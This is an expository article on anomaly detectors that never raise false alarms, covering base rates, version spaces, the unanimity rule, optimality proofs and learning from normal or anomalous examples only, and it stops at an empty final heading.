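# Anomaly detection with no false alarms: what selective classification can guarantee and what it costs

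## What is a no-mistake anomaly detector?

Anomaly detection means finding the items that don't belong in a large set of mostly ordinary data, such as an intruder's commands in a computer log, the sound of a failing bearing in a recording of factory noise, or a fraudulent payment among legitimate ones. These items are called anomalies, and the rest are called normal data. A detector is a program that examines each item, or input, and raises an alarm if it classifies the item as anomalous.

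An anomaly detector can make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm on a normal input. A missed anomaly is an anomalous input that raises no alarm. Relaxing the standard for an alarm catches more anomalies but also produces more false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) gives the example of a rule that classifies everything with a large red nose as a clown, which finds all the clowns but also includes Rudolph the reindeer.

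A no-mistake anomaly detector raises an alarm only when normal data could not have produced the input, and raises none if there is any doubt. Most detectors have no labelled anomalies to learn from, so they learn what the bulk of the data looks like and flag whatever lies far from it. The threshold is then set by intuition, which Perini and Davis note in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* is hard to check in practice. Many false alarms come from treating unusual inputs as anomalous. For example, a machine may reach a new temperature on the first hot day of the year with nothing wrong with it.

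### Why a low false alarm rate may not be enough

Suppose a system produces a million events a day, ten of them anomalous, and a detector catches all ten. Its false alarm rate, the share of normal events that trigger an alarm, is 0.1%. The detector therefore raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only ten of the roughly 1,010 alarms the staff receive, about 1%, are real.

In general, let p be the share of events that are anomalous, d the detection rate (the share of true anomalies on which an alarm sounds) and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

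pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the fraction of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on how f compares with pd. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, f would have to fall a hundredfold, from 0.1% to about 0.001%. Improving the detection rate cannot help because it is already 100%.

People tend to overlook p when they judge such a detector, which is the base-rate fallacy of Axelsson's title. Axelsson considered an imagined office network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of the alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion. At a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds are real, or 58% if the detector catches 70% of intrusions. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were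 few enough to investigate. Axelsson presents the frequencies as guesses, but the argument depends only on anomalies being very rare.

If f is exactly zero, the formula gives 1 for any p and d above zero, so whoever receives an alarm can act on it without knowing how rare anomalies are. But some operators may not need f to be zero. With one false alarm per ten million normal events, the system above would produce one false alarm and a hundred real ones every ten days, and most operators would probably be very happy with that. The case for zero is stronger where an alarm triggers something drastic without human review, or where anomalies may be far rarer than anyone has assumed.

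### What the requirement binds

A no-mistake detector can output alarm, normal, or abstain, where abstaining means giving no verdict. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) motivates the field with the example of a family doctor who refers a puzzling patient to a specialist. The referral takes time and money, but a wrong diagnosis might be worse. In what follows, an abstention raises no alarm, though an operator can pass the undecided inputs to a person or a slower test.

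A no-mistake anomaly detector raises an alarm only when the input is anomalous. It may still classify an anomaly as normal without violating this requirement. The usual requirement for a classifier that may abstain is broader, covering both false alarms and missed anomalies. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama, 2020) builds such a classifier by handling the two kinds of error separately. For each class, it finds the largest set of inputs that can be assigned to that class with few false positives. A no-mistake detector needs only the set for the anomalous class, with no false positives allowed.

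Li, Ji and colleagues (2022) point out that most anomaly detectors with rigorous guarantees control only the false positive rate, though classifying an anomaly as normal can also be a serious mistake. Their method, PAC-Wrap, wraps an existing detector to bound both error rates. This criticism is fair, and it applies to a no-mistake detector too. Someone mainly worried about missing anomalies should not rely on such a detector alone, because the absence of an alarm provides very little information. In the example of a million events, a detector that never raised an alarm would still be correct on 99.999% of them.

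A detector that never raises an alarm is useless, but it meets the requirement of no false alarms. So the absence of false alarms is worth little by itself, and we also need to know how high the detection rate can go while the requirement holds.

### The basic terms, on one machine

Suppose a machine has a single thermometer, and its normal temperatures form an interval with unknown endpoints. An engineer has investigated five past readings and established that 61, 64 and 70 °C were normal, while 52 and 83 °C were anomalous.

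The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner considers for separating normal readings from anomalous ones. Here it contains every rule that labels readings inside some interval normal and readings outside it anomalous. The problem is realizable if the true rule is in the hypothesis class and the labels contain no errors. It would not be realizable if the machine had two separate normal ranges, one when idle and one under load, or if the engineer had mislabelled a reading.

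The version space is the set of all rules in the hypothesis class that agree with every labelled example so far. For this machine, these are the intervals that start above 52 °C but no higher than 61 °C, and end at 70 °C or above but below 83 °C. There are infinitely many of them, but they agree about most temperatures. A detector that follows the unanimity rule answers only where the whole version space agrees. It outputs "normal" at 66 °C because every interval contains that temperature, and raises an alarm at 90 °C because none does. It abstains at 75 °C because some intervals end before that temperature and some after.

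A detector of this kind is a selective classifier. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define this as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g is a selection function that decides which inputs to answer. When g(x) = 1, the output is f(x), and when g(x) = 0, the classifier abstains. (They also allow values in between, for classifiers that abstain at random.) Two quantities describe its performance. Coverage is the share of all inputs that it answers, or the average of g over the distribution of inputs. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the machine produces 1,000 readings and the detector answers on 950 of them, its coverage is 95%, and if 19 of those answers are wrong, its selective risk is 19/950, or 2%.

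Neither coverage nor selective risk measures the detection rate, and both can differ greatly from it when anomalies are rare. In the earlier example of a million events with ten anomalies, a detector could correctly answer "normal" on every normal event and abstain on the ten anomalies. It would have 99.999% coverage and zero selective risk, but it would detect no anomalies. Much of the theory of selective classification concerns coverage, so its results need some reinterpretation before they apply to anomaly detection.

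The last term, the VC dimension, measures how flexible a hypothesis class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is two. Given two temperatures, say 60 and 70 °C, one interval contains both, another only the lower, another only the higher, and another neither, which gives all four labellings. If we add a third temperature at 65 °C, intervals can no longer produce every labelling, because no interval contains 60 and 70 °C but leaves out 65 °C. In ordinary learning theory, the VC dimension largely determines how many examples a learner needs, but for a learner that may never be wrong, the number also depends on other factors.

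### Certain and statistical guarantees

The alarm at 90 °C follows by deduction. The normal temperatures form an interval, 70 °C is normal and 83 °C is not, so nothing above 83 °C can be normal, however often the machine reaches 90 °C. Such a guarantee is certain, meaning that no false alarm can occur under any data distribution if the assumptions hold. El-Yaniv and Wiener demand zero risk in this sense and call it perfect learning. How often the detector answers, its coverage, depends on which examples were drawn, so the bounds they prove on coverage hold only with high probability, at least 1 − δ for a small δ chosen in advance.

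A statistical guarantee keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen positive level, usually with a stated confidence. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examines such guarantees on detectors of abnormal machine sounds, among other systems. In the common form it gives for selective classifiers, the error rate on the inputs the classifier answers stays below a budget α with confidence 1 − δ. The confidence refers to the draw of the calibration data, the labelled examples on which the user sets the threshold for answering. If the same guarantee is applied to the false alarm rate, with α at 0.1% and δ at 5%, the true rate may exceed 0.1% in up to 5% of calibrations. In the remaining 95%, there may still be nearly 1,000 false alarms per million normal events.

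The certain and statistical guarantees rest on different assumptions, so the certain one is not simply stronger. A statistical guarantee requires future inputs to resemble the calibration data, but it typically does not require the true rule to belong to any particular class. The certain guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs, but only if the problem is realizable, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the true rule. If the class does not contain it, the guarantee no longer ensures even that false alarms will be rare.

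In *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, Khosravani (2026) considers image classifiers whose scores cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. The method answers only where every such classifier that fits the labelled images gives the same label. Otherwise it abstains because the labels and assumptions do not determine an answer, which Khosravani contrasts with the common practice of abstaining when a model's confidence is low. Khosravani proves that the candidate classifiers agree, but their agreement guarantees a correct answer only if the true labelling rule is one of the candidates.

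### Where the idea comes from

The option to abstain comes from character recognition. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink, and in 1957 added an option to reject characters too degraded to identify. In 1970 Chow derived the tradeoff between errors and rejections. The machine computes the probability of each possible character given the signal, and rejects if the highest probability is below 1 − t, where t is the penalty for a rejection relative to the penalty for an error. The error rate then never exceeds t. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers. The 1957 paper already contains a short section on an "error-free system", which answers only when a single character could have produced the signal. Chow's 1970 rule does the same when t = 0. This system is almost a no-mistake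 detector, but its designer must know in advance what signals each character can produce.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, replaced that knowledge with labelled examples. Their learner produces a program with three answers, "Yes", "No" and "I don't know", and they call the learner reliable if the program answers "Yes" only on positive instances and "No" only on negative ones. A program that always answers "I don't know" passes this test, so they added a condition of usefulness: with probability at least 1 − δ, the program may answer "I don't know" on no more than a small share ε of inputs. One of their illustrations is the American tax definition of a dependent. A learner that has never been shown the case of an underage great-great-great-granddaughter, with all the generations in between dead, should answer "I don't know". Their method can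 learn arbitrarily complicated concepts in this way, but it needs a teacher who breaks each concept into simple parts and teaches one part per lesson.

El-Yaniv and Wiener then asked how much coverage is possible when the risk must be exactly zero. The answer ranges from almost all inputs to none, depending on the hypothesis class and the distribution. They wrote that earlier work had never considered perfect learning, though Chow's error-free system and Rivest and Sloan's reliable learner both come close to it. According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), El-Yaniv and Wiener extended their approach in 2011 to problems that are not realizable.

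The literature has no single name for this idea. Besides "perfect" and "reliable" learning, Balsubramani uses "zero-error learning", and other work uses "knows what it knows" learning for a setting in which inputs arrive one at a time and the learner sees the true label only when it abstains. "No-mistake" is not a standard term, so a search for it will turn up little of the work described here.

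## How does requiring unanimity rule out false alarms?

A detector that follows the unanimity rule first discards every hypothesis that misclassifies a labelled example. It then classifies a new input x only if all the remaining hypotheses, called the version space, agree on its label.

This procedure never errs if the problem is realizable. In that case, the true rule h* belongs to the hypothesis class and agrees with every label, so the detector cannot have discarded it. When all rules in the version space give the same answer, that answer matches h*, which is correct by definition. El-Yaniv and Wiener, who call the procedure the consistent selective strategy, point out that any member of the version space can supply the answers, since all members agree with h* wherever the detector answers.

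This argument doesn't depend on probability, so the verdicts are correct even if the examples are few, unrepresentative or chosen by an adversary. Poor examples only leave a larger version space, so the detector abstains more often. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, apply the same rule to translating phrases such as "area of Ohio" into formal queries. They value this robustness because the phrases a system learns from may differ from the ones it later receives.

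Rivest and Sloan had already used this argument in their series of lessons. Each lesson relies on values computed from the results of earlier ones, so errors in those values would spread. For each earlier lesson, the learner therefore keeps a list of every formula that might be correct, and it uses a new example only if all the formulas on each list agree about it. The computed values are then certain to be correct, so no error enters the later lessons.

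So a detector can safely reuse its unanimous verdicts as labels, but this doesn't let it classify any more inputs. Every hypothesis in the version space already agrees with those verdicts, so adding them to the examples eliminates no hypotheses. Khosravani proves this for the image classifiers described earlier.

### Alarms need only half of the rule

A false alarm can occur only where the detector raises an alarm, so the conditions for outputting "normal" do nothing to prevent one. An operator who cares only about false alarms can keep half of the rule: raise an alarm if every hypothesis in the version space classifies x as anomalous, and otherwise stay silent. If V is the version space, the alarm region is

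A = ⋂ {x : h(x) = anomalous}, taken over all h in V.

Since h* is one of the hypotheses in V, every input in A is anomalous according to h*, and therefore truly anomalous.

The same test can be run as a proof by contradiction. The detector assumes x is normal and adds it to the examples with that label. If no hypothesis in the class fits the enlarged set, x cannot be normal, and the detector raises an alarm. But if the version space is already empty, meaning that no hypothesis fits even the original examples, the detector will raise an alarm on every input. An implementation should therefore first check that at least one hypothesis fits the original examples.

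Learning theorists have studied this one-sided demand as positive reliable learning. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* gives spam filtering as an example where false positives are a serious problem. In *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014), the learner must find a hypothesis with almost no false positives and, subject to that, as few false negatives as possible. Because this definition allows some false positives, its guarantee is statistical, unlike that of the half rule.

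### Intervals and boxes

Suppose a machine's normal readings fill the range from 20 to 30 °C, and an engineer has confirmed anomalies at 5 and 42 °C. The hypothesis class again consists of intervals of normal temperatures. To test a reading of 45 °C, the detector adds it to the normal readings. Any interval that contains both 20 and 45 also contains 42, a known anomaly, so no interval fits and the detector raises an alarm. A reading of 41 °C raises no alarm, because the interval from 20 to 41 contains all the normal readings and neither anomaly.

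The cold end works the same way, so the detector raises an alarm at or below 5 °C and at or above 42 °C. Under the full rule, it outputs "normal" from 20 to 30 °C and abstains between 5 and 20 °C and between 30 and 42 °C. It abstains even at 41 °C, which is 11 degrees above the highest normal example and one degree below a known anomaly. A machine whose normal range extends to 41 °C could have produced the same examples, so an alarm there would be a guess.

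In this example the detector only has to find the smallest interval that contains the normal readings and x, and check whether it includes a known anomaly. This check works for any class in which the overlap of two normal regions is also a possible normal region. Any hypothesis that classifies both x and the normal examples as normal must then cover the smallest region containing them. If that region includes a known anomaly, no such hypothesis fits the examples. If it doesn't, the region is a hypothesis that fits. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, analyses the Closure algorithm, which learns such classes by taking the smallest region around the examples of one kind.

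Now suppose the machine has two sensors, and each hypothesis is a rectangle of normal readings with sides parallel to the axes. The normal readings fill the box from (0,0) to (10,10), and the only known anomaly is at (14,5). For an input at (20,300), the smallest rectangle containing both this input and the normal readings runs from 0 to 20 on the first sensor and from 0 to 300 on the second. It covers (14,5), so the detector raises an alarm. The detector also raises an alarm for any other input whose first coordinate is 14 or more, whatever the second is, because 5 lies within the second sensor's normal range.

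An input at (12,14) raises no alarm because the smallest rectangle around it and the normal readings, which runs from (0,0) to (12,14), excludes the known anomaly. An input at (12,1000) would raise none either, since no example limits how far the rectangle can extend on the second sensor. If the known anomaly were at (14,12), outside the normal range on both sensors, the detector would raise even fewer alarms. A rectangle would contain that anomaly only if it extended to at least 14 on the first sensor and at least 12 on the second. It could therefore contain (20,5) and the normal readings without containing the anomaly, so (20,5) would no longer raise an alarm. An anomaly that differs from normal data in one respect lets the detector raise more alarms than one that differs in several.

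New examples can add alarms but never cancel one. Each example can only remove hypotheses from the version space, and if all the hypotheses agree about x, the ones that remain still agree. Hanneke uses this monotonicity to bound the size of the region where hypotheses in the version space disagree.

### Why no other method can answer more often

The detector gives no answer at 41 °C, and no other method could answer there without risking an error. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that a method guaranteed never to err, for every distribution of inputs and every true rule in the class, answers only where the unanimity rule also answers.

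The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rival method has seen a sample S of m examples and classifies some input x₀ on which the hypotheses in the version space disagree.

1. The version space contains two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, that classify x₀ differently. The rival's answer matches one of them, say h₁.
2. Imagine a world in which h₂ is the true rule and only m + 1 different inputs ever occur. The input x₀ has a small probability ε, and each of the m sample points has probability (1 − ε)/m.
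3. In that world there is some chance that the training sample is exactly S. Its labels are the same too, because h₂ belongs to the version space and therefore labels S correctly.
4. The rival then has the same data as before and gives the same answer on x₀. This answer is now wrong, and x₀ makes up a share ε of all inputs.

So the rival errs in at least one possible world, contradicting the assumption that it never errs. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the proof for methods that do not randomize and say it extends easily to those that do. The comparison holds for every input, so the unanimity rule has the highest coverage of any method that never errs, whatever the distribution.

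The proof also works for alarms alone. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on x₀ although some hypothesis h₂ in the version space classifies x₀ as normal. That alarm is false if h₂ is true. For a given hypothesis class and set of examples, the half rule therefore has the highest detection rate of any detector guaranteed to raise no false alarms. Detecting more anomalies requires collecting more examples, assuming a narrower class or giving up the guarantee.

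Other researchers have reached the same conclusion in different settings. Khani and colleagues make the argument for outputs that are whole queries rather than binary labels. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) covers learners whose inputs an attacker may have altered. Under two of its three definitions of error, a reliable learner can answer only where the version space agrees. Under the third, which is stricter, it can answer on an altered input only if the version space gives the same label to every original input the attacker could have started from.

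Balsubramani points out that the theorem applies only to methods that are certain to have zero error, so a method that has zero error only with high probability might abstain less. The proof relies on an imagined world reproducing the sample S exactly, which has a positive but often tiny probability. With 20 different examples, that probability is below 20!/20²⁰, or about one in 43 million. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a method that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of ever erring.

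How much the loophole helps depends on the hypothesis class. In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) gives a learner a penalty of 1 for each abstention and K for each error, so never-wrong learning is the limit as K goes to infinity. For single cut-offs, such as "anomalous above some unknown temperature", forbidding errors raises the worst-case penalty by at most a constant factor. For boxes in two or more dimensions, forbidding errors keeps the worst-case abstention rate above a fixed level however many examples the learner gets. With any finite K, even a million, the total penalty instead falls towards zero as examples accumulate, provided that future inputs follow the same distribution as the examples.

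### Testing an input without listing the hypotheses

Linear classifiers divide the inputs with a straight line, or with a hyperplane if there are more than two features. Infinitely many lines may fit a set of examples, so a detector cannot check them one by one. El-Yaniv and Wiener's detector instead waits until an input x arrives and then runs two tests. It labels x normal, adds it to the examples, and checks whether any line still separates the two groups. It then repeats the test with x labeled anomalous. If both tests succeed, two hypotheses in the version space disagree about x, and the detector abstains. If only one succeeds, the detector gives x the label used in that test.

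An alarm takes only the first test. The detector flags x if no line can separate the normal examples plus x from the known anomalies. This happens exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups meet. (The convex hull of a set of points in the plane is the shape that a rubber band makes when stretched around them.)

Suppose the normal examples are (0,0) and (0,2), and the known anomalies are (4,0), (4,2) and (6,1). The input (5,1) lies inside the triangle formed by the three anomalies, so any line with all three on one side has (5,1) on that side too, and the detector flags it. The input (4,6) raises no alarm because the line b = 2a − 3, where a and b are the two coordinates, separates it and both normal examples from all three anomalies.

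Yet (4,6) is about 5.7 from the nearest normal example, while (5,1) is about 5.1 away. A detector that flags points far from normal data would flag (4,6) first, so no threshold on that distance can reproduce the unanimity rule here. El-Yaniv and Wiener note more generally that thresholding a classifier's scores, a common practice, does not give the optimal rule for abstaining.

The detector also flags some inputs outside the triangle, such as (8,2). The point halfway between (8,2) and the normal example (0,0) is (4,1), which is also halfway between the anomalies (4,0) and (4,2). If (8,2) were normal, (4,1) would have to be on both sides of the line. In general, the detector looks for a weighted average of the normal examples and x that equals a weighted average of the anomalies. This is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. If the detector finds such a match,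 the weights prove that the alarm is justified, and anyone can check them by hand.

In this example, the alarm region consists of the points with a ≥ 4, b ≤ a/2 and b ≥ 2 − a/2. Each of its three edges lies on a line through two of the examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with d features, the region is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, each with at least d examples on its boundary, provided the examples do not all lie in a lower-dimensional space. But the number of half-spaces can grow very fast. For 1,000 examples with 20 features, El-Yaniv and Wiener's upper bound is about 10²⁶. Testing each input as it arrives avoids computing the region.

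The example also shows how much the answers depend on the class. The full rule classifies (−50,1) as certainly normal because a half-plane extends forever, even though the point is nothing like either normal example. Anyone who finds this result absurd does not believe that a straight line separates normal from anomalous inputs, and should not trust the alarms either, since they depend on the same assumption.

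### When the test is feasible

If a class is small enough, a detector can list the version space. Rivest and Sloan could do this because each lesson in their scheme teaches a formula that joins only two variables, or their negations, with "and" or "or". With 100 variables, there are fewer than 40,000 such formulas. If a formula may join any number of the variables with "and", there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Storing the version space can therefore take an exponential amount of memory, which Balsubramani calls the major drawback of the approach.

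An older remedy was to store only the most general and the most specific hypotheses that fit the examples. But even these boundary sets can be exponentially large or infinite. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, showed that a learner can answer most questions about the version space directly from the examples if it can efficiently solve the consistency problem, which asks whether any hypothesis in the class fits a given set of labelled examples. In *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, Hirsh and colleagues (2004) proved that reasoning with version spaces is tractable if and only if the consistency problem is. The consistency problem is tractable for linear classifiers.

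The half rule requires solving one consistency problem per input x, in which the detector checks whether any hypothesis fits the examples and also classifies x as normal. Balsubramani describes how to turn this kind of problem into ordinary training, by finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors among those that give x a particular label. If the best hypothesis that classifies x as normal still makes an error on the examples, the detector can raise an alarm.

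This works only if training finds the true minimum. An incomplete search that finds no fitting hypothesis does not prove that none exists. Neural networks usually learn by gradual adjustment, which gives no such proof, so a network's failure to fit x as normal is evidence of an anomaly but does not rule out a false alarm.

When the exact test is too slow, a detector can safely check a larger set of hypotheses that contains the version space. Unanimity is harder to reach in a larger set, so the detector may raise fewer alarms, but it still raises no false ones. Khani and colleagues do this in their translation system, where each hypothesis is a table of whole numbers that records how often each word produces each part of a query. Finding such a table is NP-hard in the worst case, so they also allow fractions, which makes the problem much easier. The system then answers on fewer inputs, but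 its answers are still correct.

Khosravani's method is also cautious. It computes bounds on the scores that any consistent classifier could give an input x, and rules out a label if even the upper bound on its score is too low. With two classes, the detector raises an alarm if x is within a distance m/L of a known anomaly, where m is the margin by which the classifier must favour "anomalous" at that example and L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change. With m = 3 and L = 2, it raises an alarm for every input within 1.5 of the example. But the margins come from a trained classifier, so the alarms are certain only if the true rule has margins at least as large.

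### Why agreement among trained models is not enough

Training five or ten models on the same examples and raising an alarm when they all agree can still produce false alarms, because this checks a smaller set of hypotheses than the version space. The models may all classify x as an anomaly while a hypothesis that none of them represents fits the examples just as well and classifies x as normal.

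This happens in the example with the five points. A support vector machine finds the separating line farthest from both groups, which here is the vertical line a = 2. A hundred support vector machines trained on these points would all find this line and classify (4,6) as anomalous. But the line b = 2a − 3 also fits the points, and it puts (4,6) on the normal side. Every training method favours some fitting hypotheses over others, and it may never produce the true rule.

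Choosing models at random from the version space helps, but does not restore the guarantee. In the interval example, suppose the upper end of the normal range in each of ten models is drawn at random between 30 and 42 °C. Each model has an 11 in 12 chance of classifying 41 °C as anomalous, so all ten raise an alarm about 42% of the time, even though 41 °C may be normal. With a hundred models, the figure falls to about 0.02%. But at 41.99 °C, even a hundred models would all raise an alarm about 92% of the time.

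Khani and colleagues found an exception in which two models are enough. Their hypotheses output numbers that depend linearly on the entries of the table. If any two consistent tables give different outputs for x, then the tables that match a given one on x have zero volume within the whole set, just as a line has zero area on a sheet of paper. A second table chosen at random from a region around the first therefore has probability zero of matching it on x. So if two tables chosen in this way agree on x, all consistent tables agree, with probability 1. The method does not carry over to alarms, because models that differ can still give the same yes-or-no verdict, as when two lines in different places put x on the same side.

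In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) use agreement for a more modest purpose, to make decisions depend less on the luck of one training run. They train many models from random starting points and abstain if a statistical test on the models' votes finds no clear winner. They prove a bound on how often two such ensembles disagree, and on several datasets they found no disagreement, with abstention rates as low as 1.5%. This does not show that a decision is correct, since both ensembles can make the same mistake.

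*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) measures agreement as the probability that two models picked at random from a set of equally good ones give the same prediction. If nine out of ten models classify an input as anomalous, that probability is 80%, before adjusting for the agreement that must occur anyway. Under the unanimity rule, the one dissenting model would prevent an alarm, provided it fits all the examples. Even a score of 100% covers only the models that someone has trained.

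Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) asked several independently trained language models the same questions and measured how often they all gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 0.4% of problems in a competition mathematics set, 3% of questions in a graduate science test and 14.3% in a broad test with ten options per question. Liu calls this rate the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect such errors.

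The problem may be worse for anomaly detection, where there is only one wrong answer to any input. Language models that err can at least scatter over different wrong answers, which exposes the error. Suppose that M detectors each wrongly flag a share f of normal inputs, and that their errors have correlation ρ. With only one possible wrong answer, Liu's formula gives the share of normal inputs that all of them flag as

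∏ (fk + j)/(k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1.

If five detectors each have f = 1% and their errors are independent, all five would flag one in ten billion normal events. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, they would all flag about 500 per million.

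## Which examples can justify a certain alarm?

Normal data are usually plentiful and labelled anomalies scarce, so it would be convenient if normal examples alone could justify an alarm. Under the half rule, the detector raises an alarm on an input x only if no hypothesis fits the examples with x added as a normal example. When all the examples are normal, it can raise an alarm only if no possible normal region contains both x and the examples.

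### Normal examples alone rule nothing out

If the hypothesis class includes the rule "everything is normal", that rule fits any set of normal examples together with any x, so the detector never raises an alarm. Removing that rule doesn't help much. If the earlier machine had normal readings from 20 to 30 °C but no known anomalies, its normal range could be 20 to 1,000 °C, so a reading of 1,000 °C would raise no alarm. A million more normal readings between 20 and 30 °C wouldn't change this, because every interval that contains the earlier readings also contains the new ones.

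The problem is worse without a hypothesis class, because any set of inputs could then be the normal region. Even an input unlike anything seen before could be a rare normal one. Mehendale, Challa and colleagues (2025) note in *Radon-Nikodým Derivative* that anomaly detection is impossible if the data may follow any distribution.

Allowing a few false alarms doesn't solve the problem. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study a learner trained only on examples from a distribution of normal inputs. Later inputs come from that distribution with probability 1 − α and from an unknown anomaly distribution with probability α. The learner must find a rule that rarely raises false alarms or misses anomalies on this mixture. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the normal and anomalous regions don't overlap, so a perfect rule exists,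 and they place no limit on the number of training examples. They prove that, even so, every learning method has an expected error rate of at least α(1 − α) for some pair of distributions.

A detector that never raises an alarm errs only on the anomalies, so its error rate is α. With ten anomalies per million inputs, α is 0.00001, and α(1 − α) is only 0.001% smaller. So when anomalies are rare, no method that learns from normal data alone can guarantee a noticeably lower error rate than this detector's, unless we assume more about the two regions.

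In the proof, the normal data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for a gap of width ε, and all the anomalies are at a single point y inside that gap. A learner that draws M examples has a chance of at most Mε of drawing anything that reveals the gap. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the learner will almost always output the same rule as it would if there were no gap. If that rule classifies y as normal, it misses every anomaly. Because y could be any point between 0 and 1, the learner can avoid this only by flagging most of the range, and if there is in fact no gap, all those alarms are false.

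Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions and ask when the error rate can be made as low as desired. In some cases a fixed number of examples is enough for every pair of distributions, while in others the number needed depends on the distributions and has no upper limit. The last column of the table also shows whether normal examples can justify a certain alarm under the same assumptions.

| Assumption | Low error rate possible? | Certain alarms? |
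|---|---|---|
| The normal and anomalous regions do not overlap | No | No |
| The regions are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes, with no fixed number of examples | No |
| The regions are more than τ apart, and the normal region has a diameter below a known R | Yes, with a fixed number | Yes |
| The regions do not overlap, and the normal region is convex | Only if there is a single feature | No |
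| As in the previous row, and the normal data have a probability density | Yes, with no fixed number | No |

Even a fixed number can be enormous. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a bound for n features that grows with (2√n R/τ)ⁿ, which is about 10¹⁸ when n is 10 and R is ten times τ.

A low error rate does not make an alarm certain, as the second and fifth rows show. The method behind most of the positive results classifies an input as normal only if it cannot be anomalous under any pair of distributions that fits the examples, and flags everything else. For example, if the normal region is convex, the method flags every input outside the convex hull of the normal examples, including normal inputs that fall just outside it. The method therefore never misses an anomaly, but it raises false alarms, which a no-mistake detector must not do.

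### A limit on the size of the normal region

The third row allows certain alarms because it limits how large the normal region can be. Suppose the engineer knows that the machine's normal range is at most 15 degrees wide, and the observed normal readings span 20 to 30 °C. The normal range can't extend below 15 °C, because it includes 30 °C, or above 35 °C, because it includes 20 °C. Any reading outside 15 to 35 °C is therefore certainly anomalous, even though no one has seen an anomaly.

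In general, if the limit is w and the normal readings span a to b, the detector can raise an alarm below b − w and above a + w. As the normal readings spread out, these thresholds move closer to the normal range, but they may never reach it. If the true range is 19 to 31 °C, the normal readings never span more than 12 degrees, so the detector never raises an alarm between 16 and 19 °C or between 31 and 34 °C, however many normal readings it receives.

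With several features, a limit on the diameter of the set of normal inputs also justifies alarms. If no two normal inputs can be a distance R or more apart, every input at least R away from some normal example is anomalous. Garov and Chaudhuri assume such a limit for a different purpose, to bound the number of examples.

The limit has to come from outside the data, for example from the physics of the machine, because no number of normal readings can confirm it. Normal readings that span more than 15 degrees would refute it.

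### Known anomalies

Without a size limit, the detector needs labelled anomalies, and how much they help depends on the hypothesis class. Suppose the engineer has the machine's known anomalies at 5 and 42 °C but no normal readings. The normal range could be a narrow interval around any other temperature, so the detector can flag only exact repeats of 5 and 42 °C. With a single normal reading at 20 °C, it can again flag every temperature at or below 5 °C and at or above 42 °C.

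For linear classifiers, anomalies can justify a certain alarm without any normal examples, because every point in their convex hull is certainly anomalous. In the earlier five-point example, the detector could flag the triangle formed by the three anomalies without using either normal example. The two normal examples only extended the alarm region beyond that triangle.

If we assume that the two regions are more than τ apart, a known anomaly also justifies an alarm on any input within τ of it, because that input cannot be normal. Normal examples can justify only the verdict "normal", since no input within τ of them can be anomalous.

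### Valiant's model, with "positive" read both ways

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked what can be learned from examples of one kind. Valiant's learner has two sources of information. A routine called EXAMPLES returns a random positive example, and one called ORACLE answers whether a given input is positive. The oracle could be a human expert, Valiant suggests, or a database of past observations. The learner must output a rule that never classifies a negative input as positive, though it may miss a small share ε of the positive ones. It may fail to find such a rule with a small probability δ. (Valiant used a single parameter for both ε and δ.)

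Valiant's paper usually gets the credit for PAC learning, the standard model of learning theory, in which the learner sees positive and negative examples and may make both kinds of error. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that Valiant's paper uses a different model. Valiant ruled out false positives only because the classes in the paper could be learned without them. The restriction matters a great deal for anomaly detection, where its effect depends on which inputs count as positive.

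If "positive" means normal, the learner sees normal data and outputs a region that contains no anomalies. A detector that flags everything outside this region misses no anomalies, but it raises false alarms on up to a share ε of normal inputs. Normal data are easy to get, and nobody has to specify how anomalies are distributed. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar point from related work by Valiant, that it may be reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but one may prefer not to do so for non-elephants.

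If "positive" means anomalous, the learner sees examples of anomalies and outputs the alarm region itself. This gives a no-mistake detector, which raises no false alarms and misses at most a fraction ε of anomalies. Learning it requires a random sample of anomalies, and the limit on missed anomalies holds only if future anomalies follow the same distribution. In the rest of this section, "positive" means anomalous unless stated otherwise.

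The model's definition allows false positives with probability δ, since the learner may fail to find a valid rule, but the standard algorithm never produces a false positive.

### The closure algorithm

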